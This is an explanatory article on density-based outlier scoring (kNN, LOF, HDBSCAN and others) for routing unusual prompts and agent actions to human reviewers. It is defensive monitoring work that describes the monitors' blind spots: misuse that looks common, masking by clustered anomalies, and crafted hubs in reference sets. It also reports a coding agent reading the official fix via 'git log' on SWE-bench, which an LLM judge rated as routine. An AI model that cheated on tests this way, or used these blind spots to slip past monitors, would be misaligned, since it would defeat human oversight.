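# Density-based anomaly detection for flagging unusual prompts and AI agent actions for human review

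## What density-based detection looks for

Density-based anomaly detection is a family of statistical methods for finding data points that have few others close to them. The operator of an AI system can use it to flag user prompts or agent actions that resemble few others. People then read the flagged items and decide whether anything is wrong.

Suppose an assistant receives a million prompts a day, 100 of which are real attempts at misuse, and its operator has enough staff to read 500. If the staff choose those 500 at random, they will find a real attempt about once every twenty days. Nobody can write rules in advance for next month's misuse, because nobody knows what it will look like. The staff need a better way to choose which prompts to read, one that doesn't depend on a description of the misuse.

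### Scoring by the scarcity of neighbours

The operator first turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that locates the text in a space, much as two numbers locate a point on a map. Texts with similar meanings lie close together, and a program can measure the distances between them. The operator also embeds a large body of past traffic, called the reference set, and compares each new prompt with it.

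The comparison looks at a new prompt's k nearest neighbours, where k is a chosen number. If k is 20, the program finds the 20 reference prompts closest to the new one and measures how far away they are. All 20 will be very close for a request to shorten an email, because the reference set contains thousands of similar requests, but they will be far away for a request written in a home-made cipher. The program uses these distances to estimate local density, or how closely packed the points around a given point are. From the local density it computes an outlier score, which measures how unusual the point is relative to the reference set. The items with the highest scores go to the top of the review queue, the ordered list of flagged items that people read.

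Operators can judge the quality of the queue with a few standard measures. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags. On a million prompts, a rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms, twenty times what the staff can read. The rate has to stay below 0.05% to fit the queue. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems. If 50 of the day's 500 flagged items are real, precision is 10%, which is still a thousand times better than reading at random.

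AUROC is the chance that a random problem item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, ranked embeddings of 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones by distance from the centre of the safe texts. Plain distance gave an AUROC of 0.733, and a distance that also accounted for how the safe texts were spread around that centre gave 0.944.

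Even the higher AUROC, 0.944, means that a harmless item outranks a problem item in 5.6% of pairs. If that rate held for the million prompts, about 56,000 harmless prompts would outrank a problem prompt on average, and the review queue has room for only 500. A few problem prompts could still rank at the very top, but we can't tell from AUROC alone whether any do.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

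The density calculation does not measure harm. The statistician Hawkins defined an outlier as an observation that deviates so much from the others "as to arouse suspicion that it was generated by a different mechanism". That mechanism may be an attacker or just someone with an unusual hobby.

Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues quote that definition in *LOF* (2000), and their tests illustrate the point. They calculated the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares a point's local density with that of its neighbours, for the 375 players in the German football league's 1998/99 season. The strongest outlier was Michael Preetz, the league's top scorer. Hans-Jörg Butt, a goalkeeper who took his team's penalties and scored seven goals, ranked third. Both men were exceptional, but neither had done anything wrong.

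The same thing happens with conversations. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili and tested them on a safety classifier trained on other conversations. The classifier flagged none of them. When the researchers added a detector that measures how far a conversation lies from the training data, the combined monitor flagged 98.4%. (The detector fits one distribution to all the training conversations instead of counting neighbours.) Adding only 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced the rate to 7.6%, but someone first had to check that those conversations were harmless.

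The table below shows each combination of the two properties. An agent's action is one step, usually a tool call such as running a command or sending a file.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual | Prompt: a request for malware, written in a home-made cipher. Action: an agent sends a customer file to an outside address that no earlier task has used. The method can reach this cell. | Prompt: a cooking question in Swahili, on a service whose users nearly all write English. Action: an agent unpacks a file format from the 1980s. The method flags these too, and a reviewer has to clear them. |
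| Common | Prompt: a request for a fake bank notice, worded like thousands of ordinary requests for business letters. Action: an agent on a coding test looks up the official fix in the project's history and copies it, as dozens of other runs do. The method cannot reach this cell. | Prompt: a request to shorten an email. Action: an agent searches a codebase for the definition of a function. The method leaves these alone, correctly. |

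Items from both cells in the top row arrive in the queue together, and only a reader or a second tool that assesses harm can separate them. The bottom left cell is a more serious limit, because the fake bank notice scores about the same as the real business letters around it. Lowering the threshold helps little, since staff would have to read all of those letters to catch the notice.

An item's row depends on the reference set, but its column doesn't. A question about disassembling a virus is rare on a recipe assistant and routine on a service for security analysts. A kind of misuse can also move from the top row to the bottom one just by becoming popular, if the operator keeps adding recent traffic to the reference set without checking it.

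### Four kinds of anomaly

A density score detects some kinds of unusual items much better than others. *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, 2023) describes anomalies by several properties that can occur together. Two of its distinctions matter most for reviewing traffic.

One distinction is between global and local anomalies. A global anomaly lies in a region that is sparse compared with the whole dataset, while a local anomaly lies in a region that is sparse only compared with the normal regions nearby. Breunig and colleagues illustrate the difference with 502 points on a plane: 400 in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, one point far from both, and one just outside the tight cluster. The distant point is easy to pick out. The point beside the tight cluster also looks out of place, but no single distance cut-off isolates it if the points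 in the loose cluster are further from each other than it is from the tight cluster. If the cut-off is short enough that this point has no neighbours in range, no point in the loose cluster has any either, so they are all flagged too. With a longer cut-off, the point has neighbours in the tight cluster, and any setting that still flags it also flags many points in the loose cluster.

Prompt traffic plausibly has the same structure. Requests for short stories vary widely and would form a loose cluster, while refund requests written from a template would form a tight one. A refund request that follows the template but names somebody else's account differs only slightly from the others, but that difference is large compared with the usual variation in its cluster.

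The other distinction is between isolated and clustered anomalies. An isolated anomaly has nothing near it, while clustered anomalies come in small groups whose members can hide one another by serving as close neighbours, an effect known as masking. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a real case among agents. A coding model had taken SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair known software faults, on a faulty setup that left each project's later history readable, including the official repair. Of the model's 4,006 actions, 79 used the command "git log", which lists a project's past changes. If those 79 sit close together in a reference set, a detector with k set to 20 would find each one's 20 nearest neighbours among the other 78, and would probably score them all as ordinary. Zhong and colleagues found the group with a tool that looks for differences between where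 one model's actions are dense and where other models' actions are dense.

Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds:

- A single prompt in an invented cipher is global and isolated. Almost any density score will find it.
- The lone altered refund request is local and isolated, and finding it takes a score that adjusts for how tightly packed the neighbourhood is.
- Fifty accounts that all use the same cipher produce a global, clustered anomaly. With k at 20, each of the fifty has plenty of company.
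- Fifty accounts sending the same altered refund request produce a local, clustered anomaly, the hardest of the four, since the group is both close to normal traffic and dense in itself.

It is less clear how often each kind occurs in practice. Bouman and colleagues ran 32 detection algorithms on 52 datasets and found that roughly a quarter of the datasets behaved as local problems and the rest as global ones. They found no similar pattern for the other properties, including clustering. Their data were tables of measurements, so the proportions may not hold for prompt embeddings.

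### Where the method came from

Density-based detection began in database research in the 1990s. *A density-based algorithm for discovering clusters in large spatial databases with noise*, a 1996 paper from the University of Munich, introduced DBSCAN, an algorithm for sorting points into clusters. The user chooses a radius and a minimum number of points. A cluster starts or grows wherever a point has at least that many others within the radius, and any point that no cluster can reach is labelled "noise". Outliers were therefore a by-product, and a point either was one or wasn't. In 1999 Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues used the same density-based approach to measure how much of an outlier each point is, and the local outlier factor (LOF) followed a year later. Their stated aim was to catch rare events such as crime in electronic commerce, though the published tests used ice hockey and football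 statistics and still images from television. The same calculations could be applied to text once embeddings represented it as points.

### How it differs from classifiers and language-model judges

Most monitoring of AI systems relies on knowledge of what is bad. A trained classifier, often called a guard model when it screens conversations, learns from labelled examples of safe and unsafe text and outputs an estimate of harm. A density score needs no examples of harm. Feng and colleagues describe a guard model as answering "is this safe?" and a density-based detector as answering "is this something I've seen before?"

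Feng and colleagues also measured how well a guard model catches kinds of harm it was not trained on. They trained their own guard model on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safety training), extreme flattery and lying about failed tool calls. They then set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations would be flagged. The guard model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kinds it had trained on, but an average of only 31.3% across the seven it had not. Adding the distance detector raised the average for those seven to 38.1%, a real but modest gain. (The published averages, 38.8% and 44.8%, also include the familiar kinds.) On one of the two test sets about deceptive tool use, the combined monitor still caught only 2.7% of unsafe conversations.

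That kind of drop is easy to miss because researchers usually test a classifier on held-out examples from the same datasets it was trained on. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies a stricter test to prompt-attack classifiers. It withholds one whole dataset from training, tests on that dataset, and repeats this for each dataset.

Ganguly and colleagues go further and argue for modelling safe use alone, because an attacker needs only one form of prompt that the classifier's training missed, while the defender has to keep extending a catalogue of harmful prompts. Their system therefore works from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. This approach assumes that adversarial prompts must depart from natural language to work, which is plausible for ciphers and strings of gibberish but much less so for the fake bank notice, which needs no trick.

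A language model asked to judge each item is more flexible than a classifier, since it can follow written instructions and explain its verdict, but it still depends on whoever wrote the instructions. Zhong and colleagues showed a judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an action in which an agent used "git log" to retrieve the official fix. The judge rated the action non-suspicious and called the command "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it the report that described the exploit. This is one example with one model. Zhong and colleagues claim only that an operator can't assume a judge will catch a category of misbehaviour that nobody has told it about, not that judges will stay unreliable.

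Results from one approach can improve another. Zhong and colleagues used a benchmark of deliberately impossible coding tasks, which an agent can pass only by cheating. They added examples of cheating found with their density comparison to the judges' instructions, and the weaker judges' AUROC rose by up to 6.5 percentage points.

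## Turning prompts and actions into comparable points

Computing an outlier score requires first deciding what each point represents and which numbers describe it. Both decisions limit what a detector can find, because differences missing from those numbers cannot affect the distances between points.

### What one point stands for

Suppose an agent prepares sales reports. Throughout the day, it looks up names in its company's customer list and uploads finished reports to a partner's shared folder. It normally uploads a report first, then opens the customer list to find out whom to notify. In one session, it opens the list first, then uploads a copy of the list saved under the name of a report.

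If each action is a point, the session produces two points, each with thousands of close neighbours, and both score as ordinary. If the whole trajectory is a point, the session can stand out, but only if the numbers describing it depend on the order of the steps. In many representations they don't. For example, a common shortcut is to average the embeddings of all the steps, which gives the same result in any order.

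Scoring whole trajectories also delays the result. Zavrak (2026), *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, scores a session only after its last tool call, which suits an audit but is too late to stop an upload. Whole-trajectory scoring can also miss two unusual steps among two hundred ordinary ones. One compromise is to score each action together with the one or two before it. The pair "open the customer list, upload a file" then becomes a single point that the operator can score before the upload runs. This method would still miss the pair if the agent took a few harmless actions between the two steps.

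| One point is | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A single prompt | A strange request, as soon as it arrives | A request that the user has split into innocent-looking messages |
| A conversation | A request that builds up over several turns | One odd message, if a long ordinary exchange outweighs it |
| A single action | An unusual command or destination, before it takes effect | An unusual combination of ordinary steps |
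| A trajectory | An unusual order or combination of steps | Trouble early enough to block it |
| One account's traffic over a week | Volume, repetition and changes of habit | Which item is the problem, or a job spread over many accounts |

Larger units also leave fewer points to compare. A service that receives seven million prompts a week might have only 200,000 active accounts, and a new account has no history. Each flag also takes longer to review, because the reviewer has to read a week of an account's traffic instead of one message. Operators can score several types of unit side by side, but each type needs its own reference set, because every long conversation would look unusual compared with single prompts.

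### Four ways to describe an item

The simplest option is to embed the text of the prompt, or of the tool call and its arguments. This preserves the topic and much of the wording, but it captures exact values poorly. For example, two uploads that differ only in the name of the destination folder have nearly identical text, so their embeddings are close together even if one folder belongs to a competitor. Information is also lost when long texts are cut short. Zavrak kept only the first 512 characters of each call's arguments and of each response, so nothing after that affected the embedding.

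An operator can instead have a language model write a short summary of each action and embed the summary, as Zhong and colleagues did in *Hodoscope*. A summary such as "copies customer records to an outside folder" drops the file paths and formatting, so the same act done with different commands should have a similar embedding. But the embedding also loses anything else the summary omits. If the model bases the summary on the file name and writes "uploads a report", the customer-list session looks normal again.

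Numerical features describe how an agent acted but not what it handled. They can include the tool's name, the tool used just before it, the seconds between calls and the size of each response. A single column counting how often an upload directly follows a read would separate our example from normal sessions. But the customer list and a lunch menu of the same size would look identical.

These columns need rescaling before anyone measures distances. *Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data* (Talagala, Hyndman and Smith-Miles, 2019) points out that columns with a large variance disproportionately influence ordinary straight-line distance. A response size that varies by thousands of characters will outweigh a delay that varies by a few seconds. The paper therefore rescales every column to run from 0 to 1. One enormous response can then compress all the others into a small part of that range.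 Zavrak avoided this by first capping response length at 10,000 characters, though the cap makes a response of 10,000 characters and one of ten million look the same.

The last option is to use a model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes while it processes a text. They may hold information that doesn't appear in the model's output. Only someone with access to the model's internals can record them, and activations from different models aren't comparable, so the operator would have to rebuild the reference set after changing models. Zavrak mentions a related detector, MindGuard, that uses a model's attention weights (numbers that set how strongly each part of a text influences the others). Its developers reported an average precision of 94–99% against tools that an attacker had tampered with, but they used different data from Zavrak, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

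Distances between raw activations don't necessarily reflect differences in meaning, either. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2026), a benchmark of anomaly detection on text, tested several versions of the open model LLaMA-2, using the vector at the end of each text as its embedding. A version with extra training only in predicting hidden words had an average AUROC of 0.61 over 12 datasets and ten detectors. The average rose to 0.81 for a version that had also been trained to place related texts close together.

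### What distance means in hundreds of dimensions

Many embedding programs rescale every embedding to length 1. Programmers often compare such embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. For embeddings a and b of length 1, it is tied directly to ordinary distance:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b = 2(1 − cosine similarity)

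A similarity of 0.9 therefore means a squared distance of 0.2 and a distance of 0.45. A similarity of 0.6 means a squared distance of 0.8 and a distance of 0.89. Both measures rank neighbours in the same order, so the operator can use either to find the k nearest. The choice does affect scores that compare one distance with another. In this example, the distance doubles, while "cosine distance" (1 minus the similarity) quadruples from 0.1 to 0.4. A threshold chosen with one measure won't carry over to the other.

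Distances also become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. In three dimensions, the distances between random points on a unit sphere range from 0 to 2. Sentence embeddings often have 768 dimensions, where the cosine similarity between random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036, and nearly all distances fall between 1.34 and 1.49. The nearest point is then barely closer than the farthest, so its distance carries little information. For some kinds of data, this effect starts at 10 to 15 dimensions.

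Text embeddings avoid the worst of this because they aren't random. The embeddings of thousands of requests to shorten an email point in nearly the same direction. In *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, Durrant and Kabán study when nearest neighbours stay meaningful in any number of dimensions, including for data in which hidden common factors drive many measurements at once. Text plausibly has this structure, since topic and language each affect many dimensions of an embedding. The bunching of distances probably does most harm at the top of the review queue. A very strange prompt has only unrelated texts around it, all at about the same distance, so small chance differences can decide whether it ranks 50th or 5,000th.

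### Hubs

High-dimensional data also contains hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. If every point has a list of its five nearest neighbours (k = 5), each point appears in five lists on average. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) measured how uneven these appearances are using skewness, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few values are far above the rest. For 10,000 random, evenly spread points, the skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100. Points near the centre of the data tend to become hubs because they are a little closer than average to all the others, and in high dimensions a small difference in distance is enough. Most other points become "antihubs", which appear in few lists or none.

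Real text embeddings have the same problem. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, measured hubs in four ready-made embedding models, with k set to 10. Skewness ranged from 6.6 to 11.5 on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online forum posts, but was only about 2 on news articles and on questions from Yahoo Answers. The forum collection included 268 blank posts. Ten of these each appeared in more than 100 neighbour lists, while 252 appeared in none. Blank posts presumably all have the same embedding, so the program may have broken ties the same way each time.

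Hubs can distort outlier scores in several ways. A score that counts how many neighbour lists a point appears in would treat those 252 blank posts as isolated, although each is identical to 267 others. A score based on distance to the nearest neighbours partly measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data, so a harmful prompt that mixes several everyday topics could score low while a harmless one on a peripheral topic scores high. LOF can mistake an ordinary point for an outlier when its neighbours are mostly hubs, because the hubs are tightly surrounded and the point looks sparse by comparison.

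Rescaling embeddings to unit length should help, since it removes differences in distance from the origin. In Nielsen and Hansen's artificial data, it reduced skewness from 11.6 to 0.4. It isn't enough for real text, though. One of their models already produced unit-length embeddings and still had a skewness of 8.8 on the forum posts. They got better results by combining two corrections. The first replaces the values in each dimension with draws from a normal distribution, keeping their rank order, and then rescales the embeddings to unit length. The second, mutual proximity, converts the distance between two points into the probability that each is the other's nearest neighbour, so a pair counts as close only if each point is close to the other relative to the rest of the data. Together, the corrections reduced skewness on the forum posts to about 2 for all four ready-made models, and a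 classifier that assigns topics by nearest neighbours made 7–9% fewer errors.

An operator should be cautious about copying this. The corrections hardly changed the error rate where skewness was already low, so it makes sense to measure hubs first, for instance with the software that *scikit-hubness* (2019) describes. Nielsen and Hansen also transformed new texts together with old ones, which is awkward when a service has to score prompts as they arrive. They tested topic classification, where extreme values are mostly a nuisance. In anomaly detection, extreme values could be what marks an outlier, and forcing every dimension into a bell curve pulls them in. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) argues more generally that researchers have focused on reducing hubs and have seldom asked whether hubs are always harmful.

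Radovanović and colleagues note that hubs don't arise if a method connects all points within a fixed distance of each other instead of connecting each point to its k nearest neighbors. But a fixed distance brings back the problem of the loose and tight clusters.

Attackers can also create hubs deliberately. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes an image-search experiment in which one crafted item became the top result for 84% of test text queries. According to the paper, the usual corrections target natural hubs and offer limited protection against crafted ones. An attacker who could add k such items to a reference set might give almost any strange prompt k close neighbours.

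### How much depends on the embedding

Xiao and Fan's benchmark gives the broadest comparison of embeddings and detectors on text. They built 12 datasets from eight existing text collections, usually by labeling some categories normal and others anomalous. In one, abstracts of psychology papers are normal and abstracts from other sciences are anomalies. Others use spam text messages, negative film reviews, and emails from Enron accounts that sent only one message. They combined 33 embeddings with ten detectors, and also tested two methods designed for text.

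The embeddings ranged from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, to large language models and OpenAI's embedding services. The kNN detector scored each text by its distance to its third nearest neighbour, while LOF used 30 neighbours. The table gives AUROC averaged over the 12 datasets for five of the ten detectors.

| Detector | With GloVe | Mean over all embeddings | Best embedding for each dataset |
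|---|---|---|---|
| kNN distance | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| LOF | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| One-class SVM (draws a boundary around normal texts) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct normal texts) | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Isolation forest (counts random cuts needed to isolate a text) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Switching from an average embedding to the best one raises a given detector's score by 0.10 to 0.15. With the best embeddings, the top four detectors in the table are within 0.03 of each other, so a practitioner with a reasonable detector gains more by improving the embedding than by replacing the detector. Neural networks trained for anomaly detection had no advantage over the older, simpler methods.

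kNN had the highest average with the best embeddings, and LOF was slightly ahead of it averaged over all of them. LOF also lost less with GloVe. Perhaps its adjustment for local density makes up for some of the unevenness of a poor embedding, although Xiao and Fan didn't test that explanation.

No embedding was best in every test, and a poor choice could do far worse than guessing. On the spam messages, kNN had an AUROC of 0.24 with an embedding from one version of LLaMA-2, averaged over all the words of a message. This means that spam usually lay closer to the normal messages than other normal messages did. With another version of the same model, using the vector at the end of the message, kNN reached 0.95. The detector also mattered, since a one-class SVM scored 0.83 on the embedding on which kNN scored 0.24.

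There are two reasons to expect worse results on live traffic. First, the last column of the table assumes that someone used the labels to pick the best embedding for each dataset, which an operator can't do without labelled examples of misuse. Second, the detectors did best where normal text was all of one kind, and prompts to a general assistant are more varied. On the five DBpedia datasets, where the normal texts in each dataset belong to one category of encyclopedia entry, kNN's best results were between 0.98 and 1.00. On the 20 Newsgroups data, where normal texts came from 19 different forums and the anomalies were for-sale notices, its best result was 0.75.

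Xiao and Fan also tested a method without embeddings, in which they showed a language model 100 normal texts and asked it to rate new ones from 0 to 1 for abnormality. At detecting anomalies, Mistral-7B scored 0.56 on average and Llama 3 8B scored 0.55, while kNN on embeddings from the same families of models scored 0.79 and 0.77. Prompting was better on the two film-review datasets. On one of them, Mistral-7B scored 0.82 and the best embedding method 0.56. A good review and a bad review of the same film share a topic and most of their vocabulary, so their embeddings can be close together, but a language model can tell them apart by reading them. The same is probably true of some pairs of prompts, such as one asking how to spot a forged prescription and one asking how to write it.

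Barrett, Bajaj and Kingan (2025), in *Can LLMs Find a Needle in a Haystack?*, found that prompting works far better when the model is told what to look for. They tested GPT-4o on 12 mixtures of texts, 1–5% of which were off-topic. Its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.98 when it was told which topics were normal and which weren't. When it was given 500 texts and asked only for the ones that didn't belong, the range fell to 0.49–0.83, and older statistical methods generally did better. Its results on the forum posts were close to guessing. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better at the open-ended task.

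### Content and metadata in tool calls

Those benchmarks used ordinary documents. Zavrak compared representations on agents' tool calls, mainly with a collection called RAS-Eval, which has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker changed the arguments an agent sent to a tool, the responses it received, or both. The detectors were classifiers trained on labelled attacks, so their scores show what information a representation contains, but not how well a density score would work with it.

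Zavrak described each call in two ways. The content version embedded the arguments and the response. The metadata version recorded the tool's name, the length of the response and a hash of the arguments, a number computed from them that reveals almost nothing about their meaning. With the same kind of neural network, content gave an AUROC of 0.917 and metadata 0.640. The attacks mostly changed what passed through the tools, not which tools were called, so they were hard to detect from metadata. An operator who can't read the content for privacy reasons would get roughly the lower figure.

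The test method changed the results almost as much. Splitting sessions at random puts the same tasks in both the training and test data, so a classifier can score well by memorising which tools go with which task. Metadata had an AUROC of 0.898 under a random split, but this fell to 0.640 when Zavrak kept each task entirely on one side of the split. In the matching comparison, content fell from 0.992 to 0.891. Tests of a density detector can mislead in a similar way, because good results on familiar tasks are weak evidence of how it will perform when users bring new ones, which will themselves look unusual.

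The order of calls added little in this study. Simple classifiers that pooled the embeddings of all the calls, and so discarded their order, did best, with an AUROC of 0.975. But none of the attacks consisted of rearranging ordinary steps, so the study doesn't show whether order would expose the agent with the customer list. Even the best classifier flagged 7.1% of normal sessions, which is far too many for a review queue on a busy service. On a second collection, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the highest AUROC was 0.784.

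A possible confound is that all the RAS-Eval attacks targeted one model, while the normal sessions came from eight. A classifier could therefore have done somewhat better by recognising that model's style. Zavrak found that metadata couldn't be used to identify the model, but couldn't rule out that content could.

Small changes were the hardest to find. In one test run, a neural network caught 87% of the sessions in which the attacker had changed both arguments and responses, but only 37% of the 57 sessions in which the attacker had changed only the arguments. Swapping one file path for another moves an embedding very little. A density score would probably do worse on these sessions, because it isn't trained on labelled attacks and so can't learn that such a small movement matters.

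## Computing the outlier score

Once every prompt or action is represented as a point, the simplest outlier score is the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour. Suppose k is 2 and five points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The points at 1 and 2 each have a neighbour one unit away on both sides, so they score 1. The points at 0 and 3 score 2, because their second-nearest neighbours are two units away. The second-nearest neighbour of the point at 10 is at 2, so it scores 8, four times the next-highest score.

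A common variant takes the average distance to all k neighbours, which is 7.5 for the point at 10. Both versions are called kNN (k nearest neighbours), but one can give a high score where the other gives a low one. Suppose an odd prompt has 19 near-copies and k is 20. The distance to the 20th neighbour is large because that neighbour is outside the group, but the average is small because the other 19 distances are close to zero.

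### The local outlier factor

A kNN score uses the same distance scale in dense and sparse regions of the data. LOF, as Breunig and colleagues defined it, adjusts for local density in four steps.

The calculation starts from the k-distance of each point p, which is the distance from p to its k-th nearest neighbour. The points within that distance, including any that tie for k-th place, form the neighbourhood N(p).

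The program then finds the reachability distance of p from each neighbour o, where d(p, o) is the ordinary distance between them:

reach-dist(p, o) = max{k-distance(o), d(p, o)}

The reachability distance of p from o is the ordinary distance between them, unless p is closer to o than o's k-th nearest neighbour is, in which case it is o's k-distance. For example, the points at 0 and 1 are 1 apart, but the reachability distance of 1 from 0 is 2, because the k-distance of 0 is 2. The reachability distance of 0 from 1 is 1.

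The local reachability density is the inverse of the average reachability distance:

lrd(p) = 1 / (mean of reach-dist(p, o) over all o in N(p))

LOF is then the average density of the neighbours divided by the point's own density:

LOF(p) = (mean of lrd(o) over all o in N(p)) / lrd(p)

Here is the whole calculation for the five points:

| Point | Neighbours | k-distance | Reachability distances | Mean | lrd | LOF |
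|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 | 2 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.667 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0, 2 | 1 | 2, 1 | 1.5 | 0.667 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.667 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 2 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.667 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3, 2 | 8 | 7, 8 | 7.5 | 0.133 | 5.0 |

The point at 10 has a density of 1/7.5 and its neighbours have a density of 1/1.5. Its LOF is therefore 7.5/1.5 = 5.0, which means it is five times as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs.

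If the score used ordinary distances instead of reachability distances, the points at 0 and 3 would score 1.5 just for being at the ends of the row. Breunig and colleagues added reachability distance to reduce this kind of random variation among points that are close together, and a larger k reduces it further.

LOF is provably at least the point's smallest reachability distance divided by its neighbours' largest, and at most the point's largest divided by its neighbours' smallest. For the point at 10, the limits are 7/2 = 3.5 and 8/1 = 8. Deep inside an evenly spaced cluster, both limits are close to 1, so the score is too.

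### Why the comparison has to be local

LOF is a ratio, so shrinking the whole example by a factor of ten doesn't change the scores. The points 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 still score 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 5.0. We can then add a sparse but ordinary group at 20, 22, 24 and 26. The first group could be the templated refund requests, with the altered one at 1.0, and the second could be the more varied requests for short stories.

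| Point | Distance to second neighbour | LOF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0 and 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 (the odd one) | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| 22 and 24 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 20 and 26 | 4 | 1.0 |

LOF ranks the odd request first, whereas ranking by distance puts it below all four stories. On a real service, ranking by distance would put it below thousands of stories, and nobody would read it.

The same property can also cause false alarms. If the tight group were 100 times smaller again, so that its members differed by 0.001, a request 0.007 from the nearest member would still score 5.0, even though it could be a template with an extra comma. An operator can avoid some of these false alarms by ignoring differences below a minimum distance.

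### DBSCAN and HDBSCAN

DBSCAN uses one radius and one minimum number of neighbours to separate clusters from noise in all the data, so it struggles when groups differ in density. On the nine points above, with a minimum of two neighbours, no radius gives the right answer:

- Between 0.1 and 0.7, the odd point is noise, but so are all four sparse points.
- From 0.7 up to 2, the odd point joins the tight cluster and only the four ordinary sparse points are noise.
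- At 2 or above, the sparse points form a cluster too and nothing is noise.

HDBSCAN, a hierarchical version of DBSCAN, removes the need to choose a radius. Its two main parameters are the number of neighbours used to estimate density and the smallest group that counts as a cluster. In effect, it shrinks the radius gradually, records when each group splits or loses members, and keeps the clusters that last longest.

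With two neighbours and a minimum cluster size of four, HDBSCAN finds both groups in the example. But it doesn't label the odd point as noise, because that point belonged to the tight cluster when the cluster formed. The point dropped out later, when the radius fell below 0.8, and the rest of the cluster broke up at 0.2. An outlier score called GLOSH is calculated from these two radii. It is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75 for the odd point and 0 for every other point. So an operator who uses HDBSCAN for flagging should check this score as well as the noise label.

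### Kernel density estimation and two other approaches

Kernel density estimation (KDE) places a small hill, called a kernel, on every reference point and adds up the heights of the hills at the point in question. For n reference points x₁ to xₙ, the estimate is proportional to

f(x) = (1/n) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

K is the shape of the hill, often a bell curve, and h is its width, called the bandwidth. A low total means the point is unusual. The bandwidth usually matters much more than the shape. If h is too small, almost every point sits alone on its own hill, and if h is too large, the hills merge and hide the gaps between groups.

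KDE with a single bandwidth has the same problem as kNN distance when groups differ in density. In the nine-point example, with bell curves, h set to 1 and each point left out of its own total, the density at the odd point is about ten times the density at 22 and twenty times that at 20. Computation is another problem, since each score requires summing over the whole reference set. Bouman and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which a robust form of KDE was among the most accurate methods but often required too much computation for larger datasets.

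Mahalanobis distance and isolation forests don't use neighbours. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the average of the data, after allowing for how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. It is fast because it summarises the reference set as one average and one table of variances and covariances. But it assumes that the data form a single cluster. The average of the nine points is 10.4, so a new point there, in the middle of the empty gap, would score 0 and look normal.

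An isolation forest cuts the data at random places, usually in one feature at a time, until each point is alone. Unusual points tend to need fewer cuts, and *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) describes this number, the path length, as the basis of the score. The main parameters are the number of trees and the number of points used to build each tree. According to *Calibrating Tabular Anomaly Detection via Optimal Transport* (2026), the method works less well when anomalies form small clusters or lie next to normal points. The nine points show the second problem, since the odd point takes 2.60 cuts on average and the ordinary point at 26 takes 2.63, which gives them nearly the same score.

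### Choosing k

The choice of k can reverse a ranking. In the nine-point example, raising k from 2 to 4 lowers the LOF of the odd point from 5.0 to 0.96 and raises the LOF of each sparse point from 1.0 to 7.2. The sparse group has only four members, so each member's fourth-nearest neighbour lies outside the group, at a distance of 19 or more, in a much denser region. The odd point is now among the four nearest neighbours of every point in the tight group, which lowers the densities of those points to about its own.

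In general, k sets how large a group has to be before its members count as ordinary. With k at 20, a service with 15 Swahili speakers would flag most of what they write. A larger k catches larger bad groups, such as the fifty accounts with a shared cipher, but it also flags more small harmless groups, so any setting will miss some bad groups or flag some harmless ones.

Breunig and colleagues recommend using a range of values for k instead of a single one. The lower end should be at least 10, because below that even evenly scattered points can get high scores by chance, and 10 to 20 worked well on most of their data. The upper end should be the size of the largest group whose members could all be outliers. The program calculates LOF for every k in the range and keeps each point's highest value, since averaging could dilute a score that is high for only some values of k.

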